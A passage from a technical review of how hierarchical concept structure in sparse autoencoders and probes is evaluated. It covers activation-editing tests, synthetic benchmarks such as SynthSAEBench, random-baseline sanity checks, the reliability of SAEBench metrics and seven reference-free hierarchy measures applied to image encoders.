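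A probe may also succeed because of information in the input that training did nothing to organise. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on Pythia-1B's activations classified texts, for example by language or profession, with 94% accuracy. Probes on a copy with random weights still reached 84%. These tasks weren't hierarchical, but the same control is useful for a supervised ceiling. If a map predicts parents almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one, its accuracy is poor evidence that training produced a hierarchy.

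### Changing the parent inside the network

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. An experimenter can test whether the network uses the parent concept by changing it in the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

The LHE study does this with prompts such as "Paris is part of". It subtracts the direction for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" and adds the direction for "part of Germany":

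h ← h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

Here h is the activation at the last token of "Paris", ‖h‖ is its length, and β sets the strength of the change. The researchers apply the edit at every layer. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France". One edit changed Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player in the model's predictions, but another failed to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player.

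The table compares accuracy with the share of successful edits, using only relations that all four models had answered correctly.

| Model | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
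| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

The difference is clearest in Qwen3 14B, where LHE identifies an organism's parent correctly 80% of the time but edits succeed only 12% of the time. The researchers suggest that the representations that influence this model's predictions may not be linear. The edit might also have been too weak or too strong, or the model might have recovered the category from elsewhere in the prompt.

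When maps trained on one domain were tested on another in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed relatively high for many pairs of domains, but the success rate of edits dropped sharply, in some cases to almost zero. If an SAE feature seems to mark "parent" for both places and people, the evaluator should test it with edits in each domain before concluding that the model uses it.

An edit can count as a success even if "Germany" and "France" both become very unlikely, because "Germany" only has to become more probable than "France". The added direction might also promote the word "Germany" without changing anything else the model represents about Paris. It is better to test whether the edit has the right consequences further up the hierarchy. For example, after an edit that moves Paris to Japan, the model should also place Paris in Asia.

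RAVEL, one of the tests in SAEBench, seems to penalise edits that keep a child consistent with its parent. It scores how well an edit to SAE features changes one attribute of a city (country, continent or language) while leaving the others alone. It is reasonable to require that people in Paris still speak French, but an edit that moved Paris to Japan, and therefore to Asia, would apparently lose points for changing the continent. Anyone who uses the test on a hierarchy should leave a concept's ancestors out of the attributes that must stay fixed.

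Diera and Scherp edited SAE features instead of whole activations, but they measured the effect on their probe. For each relation in Llama, they selected the 256 of 32,768 features with the largest probe weights. Adding the hypernym features to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe classified as hypernyms by 69 percentage points. Removing them from real hypernym pairs changed the classification in 35% of cases. For hyponyms, the figures were 75 points and 41%. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect.

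They chose the features for their influence on the probe, so a large effect on the same probe is partly a result of that selection. For that reason, they make no claim about the model's own output. Their features also represent a relation between two words in a sentence, not a link between an animal feature and an elephant feature. A correct hierarchy of features could exist without any feature for "is a kind of".

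### Testing whether a parent includes its children

A parent concept should cover many different children, and edits towards a single target such as Germany don't test this. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, test whole categories, namely animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They first use a method to locate the category in activation space. Depending on the method, the result may be a single direction, a flat subspace, a curve or another shape. They then draw random points from it, mix each point s into the activation for a neutral prompt, and read the text that the model generates:

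h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

The evaluator checks whether the generated texts concern only the target category (exclusivity) and whether they cover its full range (completeness). A representation of "animal" that produces only texts about mammals scores poorly on completeness. These properties correspond to precision and recall, but the evaluator applies them to generated text and needs no graph.

The benchmark compares ten methods on four models. Affine subspaces, which are flat regions that need not pass through the origin, steered the models more reliably and covered more of each category than single directions or subspaces through the origin. Most of the advantage came from the offset, which places the region away from the origin, rather than from the directions within it. Curves did about as well as the best methods, but they apply only to categories with an order, such as days. No method consistently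 beat asking for the category in the prompt.

Different offsets complicate the comparison with SAEs. For the SAE, Appapogu and colleagues sample from the subspace spanned by the directions of the features that best predict the category, with an offset of zero. Their affine methods use the average activation of positive examples as the offset. An SAE could therefore do worse even if its features point in useful directions. Giving the SAE subspace the same offset would make the comparison fairer.

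The completeness test is the main addition for hierarchies. An evaluator could sample texts from a discovered animal concept and check whether they mention birds, fish and insects as well as mammals. This would test the parent's scope but not its links to particular child features, because the benchmark treats each category as a unit.

To test a link such as animal → elephant, the evaluator can intervene on the parent in two ways while the model processes a text about elephants. The first is to switch off the SAE's animal feature. If the elephant feature has fully absorbed it, the animal feature is already at zero and nothing changes. The second is to remove the animal direction from the activation itself, which turns a + e into e. If only the second makes the model stop treating elephants as animals, the network uses the relation, but the SAE's animal feature doesn't show it because of absorption.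 Subtracting random vectors of the same size shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the activation at all.

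## Synthetic data with a known hierarchy

When a method misses a link in a real network, it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the network never encoded the link. Synthetic data removes this doubt because the evaluator chooses the hierarchy, generates activations from it, trains the method on them, and compares the hierarchy the method finds with the chosen one. The activations don't come from a neural network, so the test can't show whether real networks contain hierarchies of the same kind.

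### Building activations from a tree

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes in detail how to generate such data. It calls the directions built into the data "features", but this report calls them "concepts" and continues to use "feature" for a unit of the SAE.

1. Draw a random direction of length 1 for each concept.
2. Arrange the concepts in trees.
3. For each sample, draw a normally distributed number for each concept. The concept fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which sets how often it fires. Correlating these numbers makes some concepts fire together more often than chance.
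4. Switch off every concept whose parent isn't firing. If siblings exclude each other, keep only one of them, chosen at random.
5. Draw a strength for each remaining concept. A child's strength can also rise and fall with its parent's.
6. Multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant vector b.

The SAE receives only the sums. The evaluator keeps the directions, the strengths and the tree.

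Step 4 makes children rarer, so step 3 has to compensate. Suppose animal should fire on 40% of samples, dog on 20% and bird on 10%, and dog and bird exclude each other. Drawing dog with probability 0.20 would leave it firing on only 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of samples. Dividing by the parent's frequency raises the draw to 0.50 for dog and 0.25 for bird. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then multiply by one plus the expected number of competing siblings, which is 1.25 for dog and 1.5 for bird. The final draws are 0.625 and 0.375. If animal has an average strength of 5 and its children 4, the samples look like this:

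| What fires | Probability | Typical activation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.600 | b |
| Animal only | 0.094 | 5·animal + b |
| Animal and dog | 0.203 | 5·animal + 4·dog + b |
| Animal and bird | 0.103 | 5·animal + 4·bird + b |

Dog and bird end up at 20.3% and 10.3%, close to their targets. The correction can't meet targets that would require mutually exclusive siblings to fire more often in total than their parent, which is impossible.

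### Two toy trees and the methods they suit

Bussmann and colleagues compared their Matryoshka SAE with a standard SAE on a small tree of concepts in 20 dimensions. The root was always on, and every other concept fired with a set probability when its parent did. Each SAE had as many features as there were concepts below the root. In the standard SAE, a parent feature stopped firing whenever one of its children fired, which is full absorption. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents stayed active, and each learned direction closely matched one true direction.

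This tree was built to produce absorption, which the Matryoshka loss is designed to discourage. The result confirms that the loss works on that problem, but it is less informative about other problems, such as having fewer features than concepts.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* adapts the same taxonomy to test the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), but changes the geometry. Directions at different levels are exactly orthogonal, while directions at the same level overlap by an amount the researchers control, a structure they call "conditional orthogonality". They compared the angles between learned directions with the true angles, separately within and across levels, and took the median of ten runs. They report that only the MP-SAE preserved both the overlap within levels and the orthogonality across them. The other SAEs, including one trained with a hierarchical objective, did not.

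This geometry suits the MP-SAE, as a small example shows. Suppose an activation is the sum of a parent direction and a child direction, both of length 1, and an absent sibling has a cosine of 0.5 with the child. The activation's dot product is 1 with the parent, 1 with the child and 0.5 with the sibling, so a simple encoder may report a sibling that isn't there. The MP-SAE subtracts the parent and then the child, which leaves nothing, so it never picks the sibling.

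The advantage depends on the levels being orthogonal. If the parent and child had a cosine similarity of 0.5, each would score 1.5 in the first comparison. The MP-SAE would then subtract 1.5 times the parent and give the child a strength of only 0.75, so both strengths would be wrong.

The two studies therefore reach different conclusions about hierarchical training with nearly the same tree. The most likely reason is the overlap between siblings. Bussmann and colleagues' true directions must have been close to orthogonal, because the learned directions matched them and overlapped little with each other. When a method's developers also choose the geometry of the data, a good result mostly shows that the method works under its own assumptions.

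### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a larger, shared test, to make such comparisons fairer. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Of these concepts, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which every concept above the lowest level has four mutually exclusive children. The rest are not part of any hierarchy. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts.

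| Level | Concepts | Among the 4,096 most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 128 |
| Children | 512 | 512 |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 1,408 |
| Tail without hierarchy | 5,504 | 0 |

The concepts' target firing frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%, and about 34 concepts fire on each sample. The concepts' firing also has weak random correlations beyond those the trees impose. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so their directions can't all be orthogonal, which is called superposition. A typical concept's direction has a largest cosine similarity of about 0.15 with any other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion concepts would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

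Their main score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It matches features to concepts one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm and averages the cosines:

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) Σ |w_j · d_i|, summing over matched pairs (i, j)

Here L is the number of features, N is the number of concepts, and w_j and d_i are the unit-length directions of feature j and concept i. An SAE with random features would score about 0.15 rather than zero, because the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others has a cosine of about 0.15.

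The F1 score measures how well each feature's firing matches the presence of a concept. It pairs each feature with the concept whose direction is most similar to the feature's own, computes the feature's F1 as a detector for that concept, and averages over all features. Several features can be paired with the same concept, so a separate "uniqueness" score counts how many different concepts the features cover.

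Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples each, at seven sparsity levels with five random seeds per level. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the activations poorly. MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each feature, fell between them. The order at the top stayed the same in a variant with two children per concept and six levels below the roots.

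The best F1 any SAE reached was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not fully extract. Allowing more active features raised recall but lowered precision.

The MP-SAE's result is the most surprising, given its success on the toy tree. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that directions overlapped more, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that its flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps to improve reconstruction. This fits the CLIP results of Grandien and colleagues, where the MP-SAE also reconstructed best but produced an empty graph. However, the benchmark lacks the geometry the MP-SAE was built for, because it draws directions at random and then pushes them apart, so sibling concepts overlap no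 more than unrelated ones.

The benchmark may also slightly favour the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested blocks end at features 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. The first block therefore has exactly one feature for each of the 128 roots. The deeper variant of the benchmark also has 128 roots, so it can't rule out this advantage, but trying other block sizes would test for it.

### Scoring links from the same ground truth

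SynthSAEBench uses trees to shape its data, but none of its scores tests whether a method recovers the links between concepts. MCC, F1 and uniqueness all evaluate features one at a time, so they can miss a serious failure, as the three-concept example shows.

Suppose an SAE has learned animal and bird correctly, but its dog feature has fully absorbed animal. The dog feature points along 5·animal + 4·dog, and the animal feature does not activate on dogs.

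| Score | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.87 | Cosines are 1, 1 and 0.62 |
| Average F1 | 0.78 | Scores are 0.66, 0.67 and 1 |
| Uniqueness | 0.67 | The dog feature's closest concept is animal |
| Link F1 | 0.67 | The method finds animal → bird but misses animal → dog |

MCC is high even though half the links are missing. F1 and uniqueness fall, but they would also fall for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. Link F1 shows directly which link the SAE lost.

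The generator stores everything needed to compute link F1 for the full benchmark:

1. Match features to concepts one-to-one, as for MCC, and reject matches below a minimum cosine.
2. Take the method's own links, or apply a link rule to the features' firing on new samples.
3. Compare the links between matched features with the generator's list of parents.
4. Apply the same link rule to the concepts' true firing, to see how well it does with perfect features.

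The trees contain 10,752 direct links. A perfect SAE that learned the 4,096 most frequent concepts could recover at most 3,968 of these links, for a recall of 0.37 and a link F1 of 0.54. Evaluators should therefore also compute scores on those 3,968 links alone, so that they don't mistake the limits of a small dictionary for bad linking.

Step 4 matters because activation coverage can't distinguish parents from other ancestors here. Whenever a concept fires, its parent and grandparent fire too, so the coverage is 1 for both. Across all the trees, a coverage rule would draw 29,184 links even with perfect features, and only 37% of them would be direct. Removing the links that a longer path makes redundant restores the exact trees.

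The standard configuration has two weaknesses as a test of links. First, it fills the trees level by level in order of frequency, so every concept has a higher target frequency than any concept at a deeper level. A method could get the levels right from frequency alone, so a control with frequency-matched false parents is essential. Second, the tail should show whether a method assigns parents to concepts that have none, but it contains only the rarest concepts, which a 4,096-feature SAE will mostly fail to learn. The software lets users change the configuration, so an evaluator can move some frequent concepts out of the trees.

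### Good reconstruction without the true concepts

A link between two features can be correct only if both features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction guarantees correct features. They generated activations from 3,200 independent concepts with no hierarchy, in 100 dimensions and with an average of 20 concepts active at once. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

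When all 3,200 concepts were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts, where a concept counts as recovered if some feature has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK recovered three concepts, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

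This is possible because there are 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, so many different sets of 20 directions can add up to roughly the same activation. A typical direction's largest cosine with any other direction is more than twice as high as in SynthSAEBench, so the exact percentages may be too pessimistic for real networks. The main finding, that explained variance can be high even when nearly all the features are wrong, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

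Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true concept and its most similar feature.

| SAE type | Variance explained, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | Variance explained, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
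| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The Matryoshka SAE ranks last here, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rank it first on the same benchmark. The score used here, unlike theirs, lets several concepts share a feature. They also modified a loss term that revives Matryoshka features that have stopped firing, and they report that this improved the SAEs, especially when few features were active. They didn't test TopK, so its lead here doesn't contradict their results. Until someone varies the training and the score separately, neither ranking can safely be attributed to the architecture.

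For real activations, where the true concepts are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues propose three random baselines. The frozen decoder fixes every feature's direction at a random value and trains everything else. The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The frozen encoder randomly sets and fixes the directions that determine when features fire, and trains the thresholds and the decoder. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy is for the single most informative feature, and RAVEL is the test of edits to a city's attributes.

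| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. Across models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, and their probing accuracy is still uncomfortably close to that of the trained SAE.

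To apply the same controls to hierarchies, an evaluator can build a graph from each frozen SAE and score it like the trained SAE's graph. The SAE with the frozen encoder is the control for links based on co-activation, because random directions determine when its features fire, and the SAE with the frozen decoder is the control for links based on feature directions. If either control gets nearly the same link F1 as the trained SAE, the agreement with the known hierarchy doesn't come from what the SAE learned.

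### Which benchmark scores follow the truth

Synthetic data can also show whether the evaluation tests themselves are reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. He added a perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones, then checked whether each test's score rose with the true MCC.

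Sparse probing picks the k features that best indicate a concept and trains a classifier on them. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether accuracy falls less on the other classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute and tests whether switching off the features for that attribute reduces this reliance. The table gives each test's rank correlation with MCC, where 1 means that the test ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC.

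| Test | Few features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single concepts (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores agree reasonably well with the ground truth. But with 16 features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones at that setting. TPP is uninformative at its usual setting of 10 features. It also tracked MCC better on concepts too rare for the SAEs to have learned, which suggests that it measures something else. On SCR with 10 features, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, TPP and SCR scores with 500 features got worse during training. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

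He left out the absorption score because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality, so the audit does not test its reliability. SynthSAEBench could be used to test it directly. One could run the absorption procedure on a parent concept from the trees, using the parent's direction in place of the first-letter probe, and compare the score with how often the parent feature is inactive when the parent concept is present.

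In another control, Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each feature fired as before but had another feature's direction. Sparse probing stayed at 0.86, and the score for how well a language model can describe the features stayed at 0.79. Both scores depend only on when features fire. Link rules based on activation coverage do too, so a coverage graph would be identical after the shuffle. A good coverage graph is therefore no evidence that the features' directions are right, which matters to anyone who wants to steer a model with them.

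### How much a synthetic failure proves

The main objection to synthetic data is that it is generated from assumptions that should themselves be tested. In SynthSAEBench, every concept is a single direction and has at most one parent. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites evidence that some concepts in real models, such as the days of the week, need several dimensions, and that some can't be read out linearly at all. Nobody knows how many concepts a real network has, how deep their hierarchy is or how much they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept these limits and add that there may be phenomena nobody has thought to model.

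They reply that the benchmark is a minimum test. SAEs assume that concepts are linear directions, so an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy this assumption is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where the assumption may be false. They also point out that the benchmark reproduces patterns from real models, including the Matryoshka SAE's strong probing results and the MP-SAE's weak ones.

The reply works well against the claim that good reconstruction is enough, because one clear counterexample refutes it. It works less well as a reason to reject a particular method. The MP-SAE relies on overlap between siblings, which SynthSAEBench lacks, so it could in principle fail there and still succeed on a network that has such overlap. A high ranking on synthetic data doesn't always carry over to a real network either. TopK was by far the best at recovering the synthetic concepts of Korznikov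 and colleagues, who regard its advantage as an artifact of the simple data. On Gemma-2-2B, its random baselines came about as close to the trained version as those of the other SAE types did.

A failure is more convincing if it persists when the generator is changed, including in ways that favour the method. For the MP-SAE, a fair change would be to give siblings' directions a shared component. Allowing a concept to have two parents would test methods that are said to go beyond trees. For example, rooster would fire only when both bird and farm animal do. If those parents are independent and each fires on 10% of samples, rooster can fire on at most 1%, so the evaluator would need to correlate the parents or generate more samples to give the SAE a reasonable chance of learning it.

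## Scoring a hierarchy without a reference

Evaluators know the true hierarchy for synthetic data but not for most real networks, and even a partial reference takes work to match and repair. Reference-free measures instead test whether a graph has properties that any good hierarchy should have, such as siblings that resemble each other. They need only the graph, the activations and the inputs. Grandien and colleagues derived seven such properties from research on semantic networks, taxonomies and SAEs, and defined a measure for each.

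### The seven measures

In the formulas below, a_f(x) is the strength of feature f on input x, and A_f(x) is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. e(x) is the vector the encoder outputs for x, such as CLIP's embedding of a photograph. P is a fraction of the evaluation inputs, and sim is cosine similarity.

Monosemanticity measures whether a feature stands for one coherent thing. It is the average similarity between pairs of inputs, and a pair counts for more if the feature fires strongly on both:

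s_m(f) = Σ ã_f(x) ã_f(y) sim(e(x), e(y)) / Σ ã_f(x) ã_f(y), summing over pairs of inputs x and y

Here ã is the strength rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that fires only on copies of one placeholder graphic would score close to 1, although it represents nothing a user of the hierarchy cares about. Grandien and colleagues found features that fire on placeholder graphics.

Hierarchical abstractness uses monosemanticity to check that a child is more specific than its parent:

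s_ha(p, c) = 1 if s_m(p) < s_m(c), and 0 otherwise

This compares how general the two features are but doesn't test whether they are related. Pictures of furniture vary more than pictures of corgis, so the link furniture → corgi would score 1.

Sibling similarity measures whether a parent's children form a sensible group. Each child c is represented by ē_c, the average vector of its 20 strongest inputs, weighted by strength:

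s_ss(p) = average of sim(ē_c, ē_d) over all pairs of children c and d of p

The parent itself doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Corgis, poodles and terriers therefore score as high under "car" as under "dog".

The remaining four measures concern how parents and children fire on the same inputs. Activation implication, the requirement that a child's presence implies its parent's, uses activation coverage under another name:

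s_ai(p, c) = P[A_p = 1, given A_c = 1]

As with coverage, a dense feature gets a high score with almost any child.

Activation dominance is the share of inputs on which the parent fires more strongly than the child, among inputs where both fire:

s_ad(p, c) = P[a_p > a_c, given A_p = A_c = 1]

The reasoning is that strong evidence for a tennis serve should, on average, be at least as strong evidence for tennis. But a feature whose activations are generally large will dominate its children regardless of what it represents. This happened in the graph that masked cosine similarity produced for the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which had an activation dominance of 0.94 even though nearly all its links pointed the wrong way.

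Refinement frequency measures how often a general concept appears together with one of its more specific forms:

s_rf(p) = P[at least one child of p is active, given A_p = 1]

Adding children can only raise this score, even if they are unrelated to the parent. A single child that nearly duplicates the parent will also bring it close to 1.

Conditional correlation measures whether a parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child:

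s_cc(p) = ρ(a_p(x), max a_c(x)), over inputs x on which at least one child c of p is active

ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both quantities put the inputs in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Two unrelated features could still score well if both respond to some third thing, such as how much of the picture the main subject fills.

Grandien and colleagues advise reading the measures in order, because sibling similarity means little if the features are incoherent, as does co-activation if the links make no sense. The first three measures are enough for exploring a network's concepts, but steering a model also requires parents and children to fire consistently.

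### Soft absorption

The table gives invented strengths for a bird feature and its two children on six photographs, all of birds.

| Photograph | Bird | Rooster | Owl | Strongest child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 6 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rooster, distant | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Owl, distant | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rooster, close | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Rooster, side view | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Owl, close | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

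The rooster feature fires on three photographs and the bird feature fires on all three, so activation implication is 3/3 = 1. For the owl feature, it is 2/2 = 1.

Conditional correlation uses the five photographs on which a child fires. From top to bottom, the bird feature's ranks are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the strongest child's ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. The squared differences add up to 38, so

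ρ = 1 − 6 × 38 / (5 × 24) = −0.90

The concept "bird" is a perfect parent when judged by coverage, but its strength falls as the evidence for a particular bird grows. An evaluator who required a strength of at least 3.5 would miss half of the photographs.

Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. It can arise from the same overlap of directions as ordinary absorption. Suppose the activation is a + t·e, where a is the bird direction, e is the orthogonal rooster correction, and t is how strongly the network represents "rooster". If the SAE's rooster feature supplies half a unit of a for every unit of e, the bird feature supplies the remaining 1 − t/2. It fires at 0.8 when t is 0.4 and at 0.4 when t is 1.2. At t = 2 it stops firing, which is ordinary absorption. Coverage is perfect as long as t stays below 2, but the correlation between the two features' activations is −1.

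A negative correlation may come from the network rather than the SAE, if the network itself represents "bird" more weakly in a close-up of a rooster. A probe for "bird" can distinguish the two cases, as it can with ordinary absorption.

### What six types of SAE produced

Grandien and colleagues applied the measures to six types of SAE, each trained with three random seeds on three encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and Google's Gemma-4 E2B, which processes both text and images. For Gemma, they used the activations for image patches at layer 26 of 35. The images came from CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. Evaluation took about 225 hours of GPU time, compared with 65 for training the SAEs, mainly because computing monosemanticity requires comparing many pairs of images.

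The table shows each graph's feature count and maximum depth in levels, both averaged over seeds. "Nested dictionaries" is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, and "nested sparsity" is that of Zaigrajew and colleagues.

| SAE type | CLIP: features | CLIP: levels | DINOv2: features | DINOv2: levels | Gemma: features | Gemma: levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 833 | 4.7 | 854 | 3.0 |
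| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.7 | 465 | 2.7 | 1,096 | 3.0 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 428 | 2.0 | 639 | 3.0 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,976 | 6.3 | 2,905 | 4.7 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 6,137 | 2.0 | 6,137 | 2.0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | – | 0 | – | 245 | 1.3 |

Maximum depth overstates how deep most graphs are, because one long chain can raise it. On CLIP, only 80 of the TopK SAE's 2,120 features lie at the third level or below, and the EWG-SAE and nested dictionaries have two or three such features each. Nested sparsity has 1,147 such features, about a third of its graph. Its features also form many small groups, averaging 4.5 children per parent, compared with 13.4 for TopK.

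On DINOv2, 12% of the TopK SAE's features lie at the third level or below, compared with 16% for nested sparsity. Grandien and colleagues' conclusion that only nested sparsity produces more than two levels is therefore too strong for DINOv2, though it describes CLIP well.

The deeper levels are also less hierarchical than they look. In the nested-sparsity graph for CLIP, second-level features are clearly more specific than first-level ones, but specificity changes little further down. Refinement frequency does rise with depth, so the lower levels mostly contain features that often fire together and differ only slightly in generality.

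The plain TopK SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, which suggests that an SAE can learn features that could form a hierarchy without any hierarchical training. It did worse on co-activation, because parents often fired without any of their children and the activation strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. The EWG-SAE was no better than the TopK SAE and often slightly worse. Nested dictionaries improved co-activation but mostly produced very general features, with monosemanticity and abstractness near chance. Nested sparsity had better co-activation and also kept specific features.

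The H-SAE shows why co-activation alone isn't enough to score a hierarchy. Its gated design guarantees high activation implication and refinement frequency, but its features were about as coherent as random sets of images. Abstractness was close to zero, meaning nearly every child was less coherent than its parent. One parent fired on living rooms and kitchens, but its children had no visible connection to either. Grandien and colleagues attribute the failure to poor child features, not to the hierarchical structure itself.

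Muchane and colleagues, who designed the H-SAE, report that it does learn a semantic hierarchy from language models and that this improves reconstruction. Both results could be right, since the failure was observed in image encoders with one configuration, and other settings might train the children better.

Soft absorption appeared in every SAE type that produced a graph. Each type had a positive average conditional correlation, but also a substantial number of groups with a negative one. The Matryoshka SAEs reduce ordinary absorption but don't remove the soft form. The H-SAE's gate doesn't prevent it either, because the gate controls whether a child fires, not how strongly. Grandien and colleagues suggest that SAEs may need weaker sparsity constraints, because a less sparse SAE with consistent parents could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

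### What the ImageNet check leaves untested

Grandien and colleagues applied their measures to ImageNet-1k's hierarchy to test whether a good hierarchy scores well. They treated each class as a feature that fires at full strength on its own images, and used up to 1,000 images per class. The hierarchy scored 0.94 for abstractness and 0.86 for sibling similarity.

The abstractness result is good evidence that monosemanticity orders concepts by generality, since chance would give about 0.5. It also implies that reversing all the links would give about 0.06. But the check contained only correct links, so it doesn't show that the measure would reject a false link such as furniture → corgi. The sibling similarity of 0.86 is harder to interpret because Grandien and colleagues give no figure for random groups of ImageNet classes. If random classes scored 0.80, siblings would be only slightly more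 alike than random classes.

The check can't validate any of the four co-activation measures. When class membership serves as the activation, activation implication and refinement frequency are always 1, because every image of a corgi is also an image of a dog. Activation dominance is always 0, because the parent's strength never exceeds the child's when both are 1. Conditional correlation is undefined, because neither strength varies.

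Testing these measures requires data in which the true strengths are known, such as the synthetic activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose generator can link a child's strength to its parent's. An evaluator could compute conditional correlation on the true concepts with and without this link, and then on SAEs with different amounts of absorption. Without the link, and with strengths drawn independently, even perfect features should have a correlation near zero. A score near zero on a real network is therefore weaker evidence of absorption than a clearly negative one.

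### Scores that come for free

All the main graphs except the H-SAE's contain only links selected for high weighted coverage, so their activation implication mostly reflects the selection threshold. The number of features that pass the threshold is more informative, and it ranges from 428 to 3,341 among the SAEs with sizeable graphs. Some of the links behind this count are still false, because unrelated features can have perfect coverage, as Cao and colleagues showed.

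An evaluation can also be circular if a method is scored on something it was trained to do. Luo and colleagues train parents to match the sum of their children, and Shen and colleagues include a term for activation coverage in their loss. A high coverage score for either method shows that the training worked as intended, but it isn't independent evidence of a good hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues propose using their seven measures as training constraints in future SAEs, which would then need to be evaluated with other measures.

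Duplicate siblings also inflate the score. Two features that fire on nearly the same images have nearly the same average vector, so they raise sibling similarity without adding a concept. Grandien and colleagues checked for this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of inputs on which both siblings fire by the number on which at least one does. Two siblings that each fire on 300 images and share 200 of them have an index of 200/400 = 0.5.

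| SAE type | Average sibling Jaccard, CLIP | Average sibling Jaccard, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.024 | 0.095 |
| EWG-SAE | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Nested dictionaries | 0.023 | 0.071 |
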